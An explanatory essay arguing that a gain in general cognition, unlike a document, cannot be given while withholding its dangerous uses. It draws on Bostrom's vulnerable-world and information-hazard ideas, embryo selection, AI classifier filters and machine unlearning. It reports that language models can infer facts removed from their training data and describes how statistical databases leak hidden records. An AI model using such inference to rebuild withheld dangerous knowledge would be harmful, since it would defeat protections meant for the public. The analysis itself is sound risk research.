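# Why enhanced general cognition cannot be gated the way dangerous information can

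## Dangerous knowledge, cognitive enhancement and the power of a single person

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that improves a person's general cognition, meaning the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across subjects, rather than their knowledge of any one subject. Much of the debate about it concerns side effects and fairness, but people who study catastrophic risk worry that someone who reasons better can work out more without help, including dangerous information. A government can restrict access to a weapon design, but it is much less clear how anyone could improve a physicist's general reasoning without also improving their ability to design weapons.

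What the government does is called gating, which means giving someone a thing while reliably withholding its dangerous part or its dangerous uses. An archive gates a collection when it lets a scholar read every folder but the sealed one. Whether anyone could gate a stronger mind in the same way depends on two older ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: how much destructive power ordinary people might come to hold, and the harm that true information can do.

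### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He also points out that people cannot put a ball back.

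Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

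The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone abhors. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power and status, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it.

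The hypothesis is conditional, so it does not predict doom. A world with a black ball in its urn could still survive by changing one of the three features, and Bostrom looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

That claim has to be modest, because the paper supports it largely with invented cases. A sceptic can fairly reply that thousands of years of drawing without a black ball are some evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends on whether future draws will resemble past ones, and informed people disagree about this. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that under present institutions someone is likely one day to discover "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions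 that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He acknowledges that he offers no detailed argument for this. He suspects that the disagreement comes from training, since physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much potential lies hidden in matter that many economists lack. If he is right, both camps are relying mostly on intuition.

A black ball could be a technology that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, gives many people an incentive to do small harms that add up, or causes a disaster that nobody intended. The kind relevant to cognitive enhancement is Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

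### Easy nukes

Bostrom's illustration of a Type-1 vulnerability starts from real history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, and so only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose it had gone otherwise, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. (Nobody can. That is what makes it a thought experiment.)

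Szilard now has a secret to keep, but few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the secret. Suppose he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Students shut out of their field try to guess the reason, some guess correctly, and some of those talk. Scientists in other countries make the same discovery independently. Meanwhile, general science advances until "any STEM student with an inventive mindset" can take the step that once required a genius. The authorities could try to confiscate glass and batteries instead, but Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed before they finished.

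In this story, hundreds of people devastate civilization by each destroying one city, so the number of people able to destroy a city matters a great deal. Nobody can devastate civilization alone, since building hundreds of bombs and carrying them undetected to hundreds of cities would still be very hard for one person.

Even if people become no more malicious, an attack becomes more likely as more of them gain the ability to carry it out. Let *N* be the number of people able to carry out such an attack and *p* the share of them who would choose to. The expected number of attackers is *N* × *p*, and if people choose independently, the chance of at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a million. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. If ten million have it, the expected number of attackers is ten,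 and the chance of there being none is less than one in ten thousand.

The calculation assumes that able people are as likely to be destructive as anyone else, but they may not be. Bostrom more carefully refers to the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the set of people whom the technology empowers. If people with years of scientific training tend to be patient and have a stake in society, the overlap will be smaller than the simple product. But the correlation would have to be very strong to cancel a ten-thousandfold rise in *N*, and Bostrom offers no measurement of it.

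The number of able people at which a world becomes vulnerable also isn't fixed, because a more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and yields only a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort instead produced a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

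In the cases so far, the danger has grown because the task got easier. But how easy a task is also depends on who attempts it. In Bostrom's story, public knowledge accumulates until an ordinary student can take the last step. Cognitive enhancement could produce the same result without any new public knowledge, by making the student more capable. *N* rises either way. Nielsen similarly notes in passing that intelligence augmentation, which some people favour as a protection against dangerous AI, may also create new risks of misuse.

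### Information hazards

The obvious response to easy nukes is to keep the secret. Such a secret poses an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. False information can also do plenty of damage, but the definition excludes it.

The term "information hazard" is easy to overuse. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that a hazard is a risk, not a certain harm, and that it may be as tiny as the risk of giving away the end of a film. Information can also carry a real hazard and still be worth sharing because it does more good than damage. The same piece warns that applying the label to all biological research would not be useful.

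Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be passed on, three of which matter here. A *data hazard* lies in specific details. For example, a burglar could learn where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home.

An *idea hazard* is a risk posed by a general idea, even without the details. For example, if a magician's rival learns only that a famous vanishing act depends on a twin, he can work out the script and stage plan over a weekend.

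An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that was already available. If a teacher tells her class not to look at the answers in the back of the book, she reveals nothing, since every pupil owns the book, but more of them will look. Bostrom's real example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

How hazardous a piece of information is depends partly on who receives it. Data are useful to almost anyone who can follow them, but an idea is useful only to someone who can fill in what is missing. Bostrom writes that the bare idea may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". The conjuror's rival needed only one word because he was already a conjuror, whereas a spectator might need the whole stage plan. If some intervention made the spectator much better at working things out, a hint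 that had been safe for him to hear would no longer be safe. A censor who sorts documents into harmless and dangerous is assuming something about what their readers can work out, and enhancement changes what they can work out.

### What cognitive enhancement is, and what exists

Advocates of large increases in human cognitive ability call their goal human intelligence amplification. One advocate, who writes as tsvibt, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that it would make humanity safer. A sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects the reasons to fear the opposite. It loosely defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems limited by thinking rather than by strength or money, and it calls an increase "strong" if it is roughly 30 or 50 IQ points. On the usual scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of 30 would take an average person to about the top 2 per cent. The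 definition leaves out kindness and conscientiousness, so a person could receive the full gain without any change in their motives. For this reason, some writers want moral improvement to accompany it.

The main proposed methods of enhancing cognition are embryo selection, gene editing, drugs, brain implants and uplift, which is enhancement by a far more capable AI. Only embryo selection is on sale as a way to raise general cognition in the next generation.

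Embryo selection starts with embryos a couple has already produced through IVF. A company reads each embryo's DNA and combines thousands of tiny genetic influences into a polygenic score, and the parents then choose which embryo to implant. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that sell polygenic selection. Stein (2026) reported for NPR in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight's screening includes IQ.

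The boldest recent claim comes from Nucleus, which in September 2026 announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That figure is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents without the test would pick an embryo more or less at random, so the fair comparison is between the top embryo and an average one, and the company's own whitepaper puts that gap at about 7 points. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 points, which it presents as an upper bound on what such scores could achieve.

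Even the company's number is far from strong enhancement. If scores follow a bell curve, Nucleus's figures imply that predicted IQ among one couple's embryos has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the 7 points. To find an embryo 30 points above the mean, the couple would have to choose from roughly ten billion.

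The 7 points are also in some doubt. The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ in a group, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) calls polygenic screening unproven even for disease, and holds that nobody should use it to select traits such as intelligence. The genetics researcher Ralph Porneso observes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that scientists are divided. Live Science reports that the UK, Germany and France have banned the practice, though with loopholes. The practice is also slow, since a child enhanced as an embryo would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, as a commenter on the advocacy post *New cause area* (2026) pointed out.

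The other methods are speculative as routes to a large gain. Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. Each genetic influence on intelligence is tiny, so an editor would presumably have to make a great many changes safely at once. The post's author, TsviBT, groups such genomic choices by parents as "reprogenetics" and considers them "likely technically feasible", though this is an advocate's forecast. Stimulant drugs help some people concentrate, but no drug on the market adds 30 IQ points. Brain implants exist too, mostly in trials with patients who have lost movement or speech. A reply in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that implants or signalling molecules could work much faster than genetics, but only "in theory". Uplift by an AI does not exist. Today's AI systems extend what their users can do during a task, which is different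 from raising the users' own ability.

### An AI that could offer uplift

The problem is hardest without these practical limits. Suppose an AI is far more capable than any human and is aligned, meaning that its aims are good for people and it acts on them reliably. It has found a safe way to raise a person's general cognition toward its own level. People ask it to do so, most of them for excellent reasons. A doctor wants to understand the disease she treats, and a parent wants to keep up with a child who has already had the procedure.

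An AI that only does work for people can withhold dangerous information from them. It can help a doctor with a thousand questions and decline the one whose answer would let somebody kill on a large scale. Once the AI has enhanced her general cognition, she no longer needs to ask, and it cannot decline when she or another recipient works out the answer alone years later.

Refusing enhancement to everyone also has drawbacks. Tsvibt argues that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones, so extra brainpower should favour the good. He also argues that widely shared enhancement would strengthen the moral majority that keeps dangerous people in check. This may well hold for most crimes, but it is less reassuring where a single success is enough for catastrophe, because the majority would have to stop every attempt.

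*HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because it considers restricting access largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Human societies may be unable to restrict access, but an AI that was the only supplier could do so if it judged that it should. It would therefore have to decide whether to offer uplift at all, and if so to whom, how quickly, and with what protections already in place.

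## What gating requires, and the argument stated premise by premise

Anyone who wants to give something away and hold back its dangers has to be able to do four things:

- identify the dangerous part in advance;
- separate it from the rest;
- keep it from the recipient, by every route and not only the obvious one;
- withdraw the gift if things go wrong.

A document, an AI model that people reach through a filtered service, and an enhanced brain meet these conditions to very different degrees.

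| | Document | Filtered AI service | Enhanced brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Usually | Roughly, one request at a time | No, the possible lines of thought are open-ended |
| Separate | Usually | In the answers, not in the model | No known way |
| Keep from the recipient | Until someone leaks it or works it out | Mostly, while the filter works | No |
| Withdraw | Only while copies are few | Yes, though users keep what they have learned | Barely, and not what the person has already worked out |

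### A document

The White House's *21st Century Government* page carries President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information, which is close to a set of instructions for gating information. Officials must mark which portions of a document are secret. When only a small part is secret, they should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that everyone else can read the rest.

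Separation is already difficult here. The order lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal a connection that no single item does. But a reader who already has the items can make the connection without help. The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't stop an outsider from working out the same thing independently.

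Withdrawing information is harder still. Once the government has properly released something, an agency head can reclassify it only if, among other conditions, officials can reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention" to it. A report on ten thousand desks fails that test because hunting down the copies would create an attention hazard, as Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did.

The order also mostly leaves general understanding unrestricted. Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. American arms-export rules draw a similar line. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), covers blueprints, plans and instructions for military equipment, but excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". This division works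 tolerably well as long as few people can work out the blueprints from the principles, but enhancement would let more people do so.

### A filtered AI service

The supplier of an AI service can gate access to an ability without weakening the ability itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the AI developer released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had described the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way. The public version therefore has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, with stricter limits on their use.

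DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* explains that prompts to Fable 5 pass through classifiers, programs that flag requests touching on subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This makes identification easier, because the filter only has to detect risky requests as they arrive, and nobody has to list every dangerous answer beforehand. It is also crude, since a filter that reacts to whole subjects will stop some harmless questions. The article says Anthropic warns that the precautions are imperfect and may hinder performance when they shouldn't.

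Developers could try to remove the dangerous part from the model itself, a technique called machine unlearning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this works best for specific, identifiable data, such as one person's private details. Capabilities, by contrast, arise from many pieces of knowledge working together, so a model may rebuild a removed ability from harmless material it kept. Removal can also cause harm, because a model that no longer understands a type of security flaw may fail to avoid it. These difficulties help explain why filtering the answers appeals even to a company that built the model and can inspect all of it.

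The supplier can also close the service. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Users kept what they had learned, but they could no longer ask the models new questions.

### An enhanced brain

Now suppose the doctor who wants to understand a disease receives a large, permanent gain in general cognition. The supplier gives her no facts, so there is no text to mark as secret. It is also unclear which part of the gain would be dangerous, because she needs the same skill to work out how a toxin damages a cell as to work out how a drug might prevent the damage. To block harmful uses in advance, the supplier would have to foresee every line of thought that could lead to one.

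A filter also needs a request to inspect, but an enhanced doctor can think through a problem without sending one. She may come across a dangerous answer while looking for something else.

Whether anyone could withdraw the gain depends on the method. A drug wears off and a surgeon might remove an implant, but a person keeps for life the genes her parents chose. Even withdrawing a reversible gain would not undo the conclusions she had already reached and perhaps written down. And taking away part of a person's mind against her will is a much graver act than closing her account.

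In this respect an enhanced brain is more like an AI model that people have downloaded than one they use on a developer's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that such models "come with no undo button". The comparison isn't perfect, since a brain can't be copied onto other machines.

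A supplier could try to avoid the problem by doing the extra thinking on its own computers and sending the results to the doctor through an implant. It could then filter the results or cut the connection. But this would be a filtered service with an unusually close connection to its user. The doctor's own reasoning would be no better than before, and she would lose the benefit whenever the connection ended. Some people might happily accept that, but it isn't what the parent who wants to keep up with an enhanced child is asking for.

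### The argument

If nobody can gate the ability, a supplier might still hope to rely on gating the facts. It would enhance people's reasoning but keep the dangerous information locked away. The argument against relying on this has six premises:

1. Some knowledge would let one person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. Some of that knowledge is derivable from knowledge that ordinary science and medicine need.
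3. Having the knowledge is enough, or nearly enough, to act on it.
4. Better general cognition makes rederivation cheaper, where rederivation means working out a withheld fact from what one already knows or can observe.
5. Nobody can raise general cognition and leave out the reasoning that rederivation uses.
6. Among many recipients, some would use the result or spread it.

Therefore, withholding the facts does not protect people for long, and protection must come from elsewhere.

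Premises 1 to 3 have to be true of the same piece of knowledge, so the argument needs at least one fact that is catastrophic, derivable and easy to act on. This is a stronger claim than it seems when the premises are read separately. A launch code could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, but nobody can deduce it. The physics of fission is derivable, but acting on it requires uranium.

The argument also needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, should give all six together only about a 53 per cent chance. That is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who finds the conclusion obvious. But the figure is less reassuring for a supplier of uplift, who would have to take even a much smaller chance of catastrophe seriously.

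### Which premises are empirical

Premise 1 is empirical, although it is partly about discoveries nobody has made. It underlies Bostrom's urn and Nielsen's recipes for ruin. If it is false, people may still discover things that governments would prefer to keep unknown, but the resulting crimes and accidents will be of a size that societies already survive. The argument would then give little reason to treat enhancement differently from education.

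Premise 2 is also empirical, since it concerns how closely dangerous knowledge is tied to useful knowledge. It has a conceptual limit, because nobody can reason their way to an arbitrary fact such as a random password (see "Which dangerous facts can be worked out again"). The conclusion would fail completely if all catastrophic facts were like passwords, or followed only from specialist knowledge that medicine could do without, because a government could then restrict access to them and enhancement would not help anyone work them out.

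People disagree most about premise 3. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence and knowledge from control, meaning the actions an agent can carry out with its tools, access and permissions. Without control, even perfect knowledge has almost no effect on the world. He is writing about AI systems, but a person who understands bombs and can't obtain uranium is in the same position. If premise 3 is false, half of the conclusion survives, because the secret still gets out but whoever controls the uranium already provides protection (see "Experiments, materials and practical skill as limits on reasoning"). The premise could also hold in some fields and fail in others. Luuk accepts that purely digital settings are an exception, because trial and error is fast there and a physical barrier may be missing.

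### The premises that are partly true by definition

Premise 4 is nearly true by definition, since working out a withheld fact is one of the problems general cognition helps solve. How much less effort it takes with enhanced cognition is an empirical question.

In a simple model of Luuk's, a researcher chooses which hypothesis to test next, and only a share *r* of the candidates are good. With probability *β* she picks a good one through insight, and otherwise she picks at random. Each test therefore succeeds with probability *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. If one candidate in a hundred is good, she needs about nine tests on average when *β* is 0.1, and about 1.1 if enhancement raises *β* to 0.9. A search that would have taken fifty years would then take about six.

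In the same model, the speed-up can't exceed the ratio between the two values of *β*, which here is nine, however rare the good candidates are. If half the candidates are good, the speed-up is less than two, because even a poor guesser soon succeeds. Enhancement also doesn't shorten each test. Nobody has measured *β* in people, so the numbers only illustrate how enhancement could shorten a search.

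If premise 4 proved false in practice, perhaps because experiments rather than ideas limit the pace of research, secrets would last about as long as they do today. That may still not be long, since unenhanced scientists also make the same discoveries independently, as in Bostrom's story of easy nukes (see "Cases in which withheld knowledge was found again").

Premise 5 is trivially true if "general" means "in every subject", because an enhancement that leaves out one subject then isn't general. The interesting version is an empirical claim about minds, that nobody can provide most of the benefits people want from enhancement while leaving out the reasoning that leads to dangerous facts. This may be false. The trouble with unlearning that Barez and colleagues describe suggests it could be true, but their work concerns artificial networks and current methods. If a supplier could make such a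 selective enhancement, the doctor could benefit from it, and the secrets would be about as safe from her as before (see "Whether enhancement can be confined to safe subjects").

### Recipients, and what "elsewhere" means

Premise 6 is a statistical claim about people, and it can hold even if few of them are murderous. A recipient might publish a dangerous result to impress colleagues. In Bostrom's story, an opponent of the research ban might release the secret to show that the ban doesn't work. Careful selection of recipients would make both less likely, and might make premise 6 false for a small enough group. The supplier could then enhance that group without relying on secrecy.

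In a large population, making destructive motives rarer may not reduce the risk much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need hundreds of attackers or just one. If it needs just one, half of a large number of willing people is still far too many (see "Choosing recipients and improving motives").

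If all six premises hold, we need some other protection, but there may not be any, and we might simply remain in danger. Restricting materials doesn't help if the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to be caught. Bostrom looks instead to much stronger policing, which would restrict freedom in ways many people would find intolerable.

### Two stronger claims

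The argument allows that secrecy is sometimes useful. Some secrets are arbitrary facts that better reasoning can't derive, and even a derivable secret can hold for a while. Bostrom regards censorship as "at best a stopgap measure", but thinks a short delay can help, especially if people use it to develop protective technologies before the destructive ones arrive. Luuk goes further and considers restricting knowledge one of the main safety measures, because intelligence can do little without the knowledge a task requires.

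The American classification system already treats most secrets as temporary. Under the 2009 order, officials normally set an end date no more than 25 years away, and they may not keep anything secret indefinitely. The White House page lists two exemptions from the normal limit, for information that would identify a confidential source and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Enhancement would affect the two differently. However intelligent people became, they couldn't deduce a spy's name from general knowledge, but they might be able to work out a design concept from physics taught at universities.

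The other claim is that a supplier should refuse to enhance anyone. This follows from the six premises only if we add that no other protection is good enough, that refusal would do less harm than it prevents, and that people couldn't get the same enhancement from someone else. Any of these could be false. Refusal would harm the doctor's patients, and it might harm everyone else too, if enhanced researchers would have found a defence against a weapon that somebody was going to invent anyway. Bostrom is wary of broad prohibitions. He supports holding back particularly dangerous lines of research, but he thinks that stopping technological development altogether would amount to an existential catastrophe.

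## Which dangerous facts can be worked out again

Premise 2 is that people could work out some catastrophic knowledge from what ordinary science and medicine need. It depends on the difference between derivable and arbitrary facts. People can work out a derivable fact, such as the physics of fission, from reasoning and ordinary evidence, but they can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a launch code, by reasoning from general knowledge.

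### A random key and a law of nature

The clearest example of an arbitrary fact is a random encryption key. A computer scrambles a message with the key, which is a string of ones and zeros, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. In 2001 the US government adopted a cipher called the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, whose shortest keys are 128 bits long. If someone chooses each bit by tossing a coin, all the possible keys are equally likely, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, according to NIST's *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*. (NIST is the US agency for technical standards.)

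A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try every possible 128-bit key. That is about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Intelligence does not shorten the search, because no key is a better guess than any other and a wrong guess rules out only one key.

Faster machines do make keys easier to find. AES replaced an older standard, DES, which had only about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys, and the same machine could try them all in less than a tenth of a second. NIST recounts that after DES had been in use for about twenty years, people built special hardware that could find a key in a few hours. But the remedy is easy, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A government worried about cleverer citizens could protect its passwords by making them longer.

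Secrecy could not stop people from working out a law of nature again, because one observation can eliminate many candidate laws at once. Suppose a physicist believes that gravity weakens as some power of distance but doesn't know which power. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller than the apple's. Since 3,600 is 60 squared, this comparison eliminates every power except the square, and the physicist can make it without access to any secret document.

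If each observation rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 128 observations are enough to pick one out of 3.4 × 10^38. Better reasoners choose observations that split the possibilities more evenly, and they notice more of what each observation rules out. Somebody still has to make the observations, and that can be slow (see "Experiments, materials and practical skill as limits on reasoning").

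### Arbitrary facts that leave traces

An encryption key becomes slightly less safe once someone uses it, because the encrypted message depends on the key and the encryption procedure is public. If the procedure has a flaw, a good mathematician may be able to learn something about the key from the message.

The known flaws in AES are tiny. The cryptographers Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger found the first attack on the full 128-bit version that is faster than trying every key, according to their paper's abstract, which is quoted in the blog post *New Attack on AES* (2011). The attack takes about 2^126.1 steps instead of 2^128, making it nearly four times faster. With it, the imaginary machine would need about three trillion years instead of ten trillion.

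A newer result shows that the gain can be much larger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. One version of HAWK was designed to have 128 bits of security, and the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, estimates that the attack removes at least 20. That leaves at most 108 bits and, speculatively, as few as 81. If each step took as long as one of the guesses above, breaking 108 bits would take about ten million years and breaking 81 bits about a month.

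The same model also attacked AES, but it only improved on earlier attacks against a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Aumasson sees no threat to the real cipher. He suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

HAWK's weakness could be worked out from its published design, which anyone could examine. An arbitrary secret can't be derived this way, so its safety depends on what connects it to the outside world. A launch code on a sheet of paper in a safe has almost no such connection, so a much cleverer enemy is hardly more dangerous than a stupid one.

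### Measured values, gene sequences and hidden places

Many secrets fall somewhere between a random key and a law of nature. A physical constant, such as a material's melting point, is one example. Theory may establish that the material melts at a definite temperature without giving a practical way to calculate it. Reasoning alone then can't supply the number, but anyone with a furnace and a thermometer can measure it. Keeping the number secret therefore protects it only from people who can't make the measurement. Better theory can also let people calculate a number they previously had to measure.

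Bostrom gives two examples of a data hazard, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Much of the blueprint can be worked out from physics, but the genetic sequence is partly the result of evolutionary accidents. DNA has four letters, so a gene of 1,000 letters has about 10^602 possible sequences, and nobody could deduce which one a particular organism carries.

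That protects a sequence only from someone who needs that exact sequence and has no sample to read it from. Many different sequences can do the same job, so a chemist who wants an enzyme that removes stains doesn't need the one in a competitor's files. Whether a secret is arbitrary therefore depends on what the person wants. Only one launch code opens the lock, but many designs may produce a working machine, so the arbitrary choices in a blueprint, such as the size of the bolts, give hardly any protection.

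A hidden place is usually an arbitrary fact too, because somebody chose it, but it can be worked out from several distances that don't reveal it individually. If someone learns how far a hidden city is from Sydney, they know it lies on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second known city narrows the circle to two points, and a third distance normally settles which one is right.

If developers remove dangerous knowledge from an AI language model's training data, the model might still infer it from hints scattered across other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could make this kind of inference without being asked to. The researchers gave real cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of slightly inaccurate distances and directions between these and known cities. Every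 known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single fact would reveal much. The models could then often identify City 50337 and answer questions about which country it was in and what people ate there.

The models were unreliable, though they consistently beat the baseline. The more capable GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them, including inferring a coin's bias from single tosses. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o could use facts about fictional chatbots to work out which of them had produced some sample replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. These puzzles are artificial, and the models differ in more than their ability to reason. Still, the results are some direct evidence that the same facts can be safe to give to one reader and unsafe to give to a more capable one.

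### How harmless facts combine

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave what is still the standard example of an overlooked inference that anyone could have made. He had noticed two groups of medical articles.

In one group of papers, researchers reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump, and blood vessels less prone to tighten. The other group was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the vessels in the fingers and toes tighten so much that the skin turns white or blue. Researchers reported that patients tended to have viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily, and overreactive vessels. The obvious inference from the two groups together is that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

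But the two groups of researchers did not cite each other, and Swanson found no article that made the connection. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge", because every piece was in the library but nobody had read them together.

Swanson derived a hypothesis, and only testing it in patients could show whether it was true. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients were randomly assigned to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* describes the evidence for such supplements as still preliminary, but stronger for patients whose Raynaud's has no underlying disease.

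A dangerous conclusion could be split across the published research in the same way. A censor would have trouble removing it, because each half would look harmless and be useful to somebody. Deleting the research on blood viscosity, for example, would harm patients with heart disease. Such a conclusion would stay hidden mostly because there are so many places to look. If medicine had 10,000 specialised topics, there would be about 50 million pairs of them, and nearly all would yield nothing. A person who could read faster, remember more and see sooner that a pair was hopeless would have an advantage in this search.

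Computer scientists have studied the censor's problem in statistical databases, which release totals and averages for groups of people but hide individual records. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) uses the term "inference problem" for the difficulty of stopping users from working out the hidden records.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) describes a database of twelve people at an invented university college. The database rejects any query about fewer than two people or more than ten. A colleague knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science and wants to find out her salary. The database rejects a direct query for it but accepts two other queries.

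| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference, which must be Dodd | 1 | $15,000 |

Neither answer reveals anybody's salary, and both obey the rule. The same paper proves that almost every such database has a "general tracker", a group that a questioner can use to work out forbidden statistics without knowing anything about anyone in advance. It concludes that severe limits on group size would make the database useless before they made it secure.

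A more careful censor would check each new answer against everything already released, but a hundred harmless documents form 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 combinations of any size. Denning and Schlorer note that even in a simple table of numbers, proving that nobody can deduce a particular entry is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow. A database censor at least knows which entries are sensitive, whereas the censor of a scientific library would have to recognise a dangerous conclusion that nobody has drawn yet.

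The US Census Bureau faced the inference problem on a national scale. After the 2010 census it published more than 150 billion statistics, on the assumption that totals were safer than individual records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and searched for individual records whose totals matched all of them. They report that an outsider could recover every record exactly in 70 per cent of census blocks, which held 97 million people, and could confirm from published data alone that those records were correct. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

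In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to earlier results from the same programme, arguing that a practically infinite number of different reconstructions fit the published tables, so finding one proves little. This is the right objection to make, because inference fails when the evidence leaves too many possibilities open, but Abowd and colleagues claim to have ruled out the alternatives for the 97 million. Even so, the Bureau had swapped some households' locations before it made the tables, so an exact reconstruction recovers the swapped file, which does not always match the truth.

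For the 2020 census the Bureau added small random errors to its statistics, and Abowd and colleagues report that this defeats the reconstruction while leaving the figures accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. So gating can work even against clever inference. It worked here because the Bureau is the only source of its tables and a slightly wrong total is still useful. Science meets neither condition. If a publisher put small errors into a chemistry textbook, students would discover them in the laboratory, and doctors need the correct figures.

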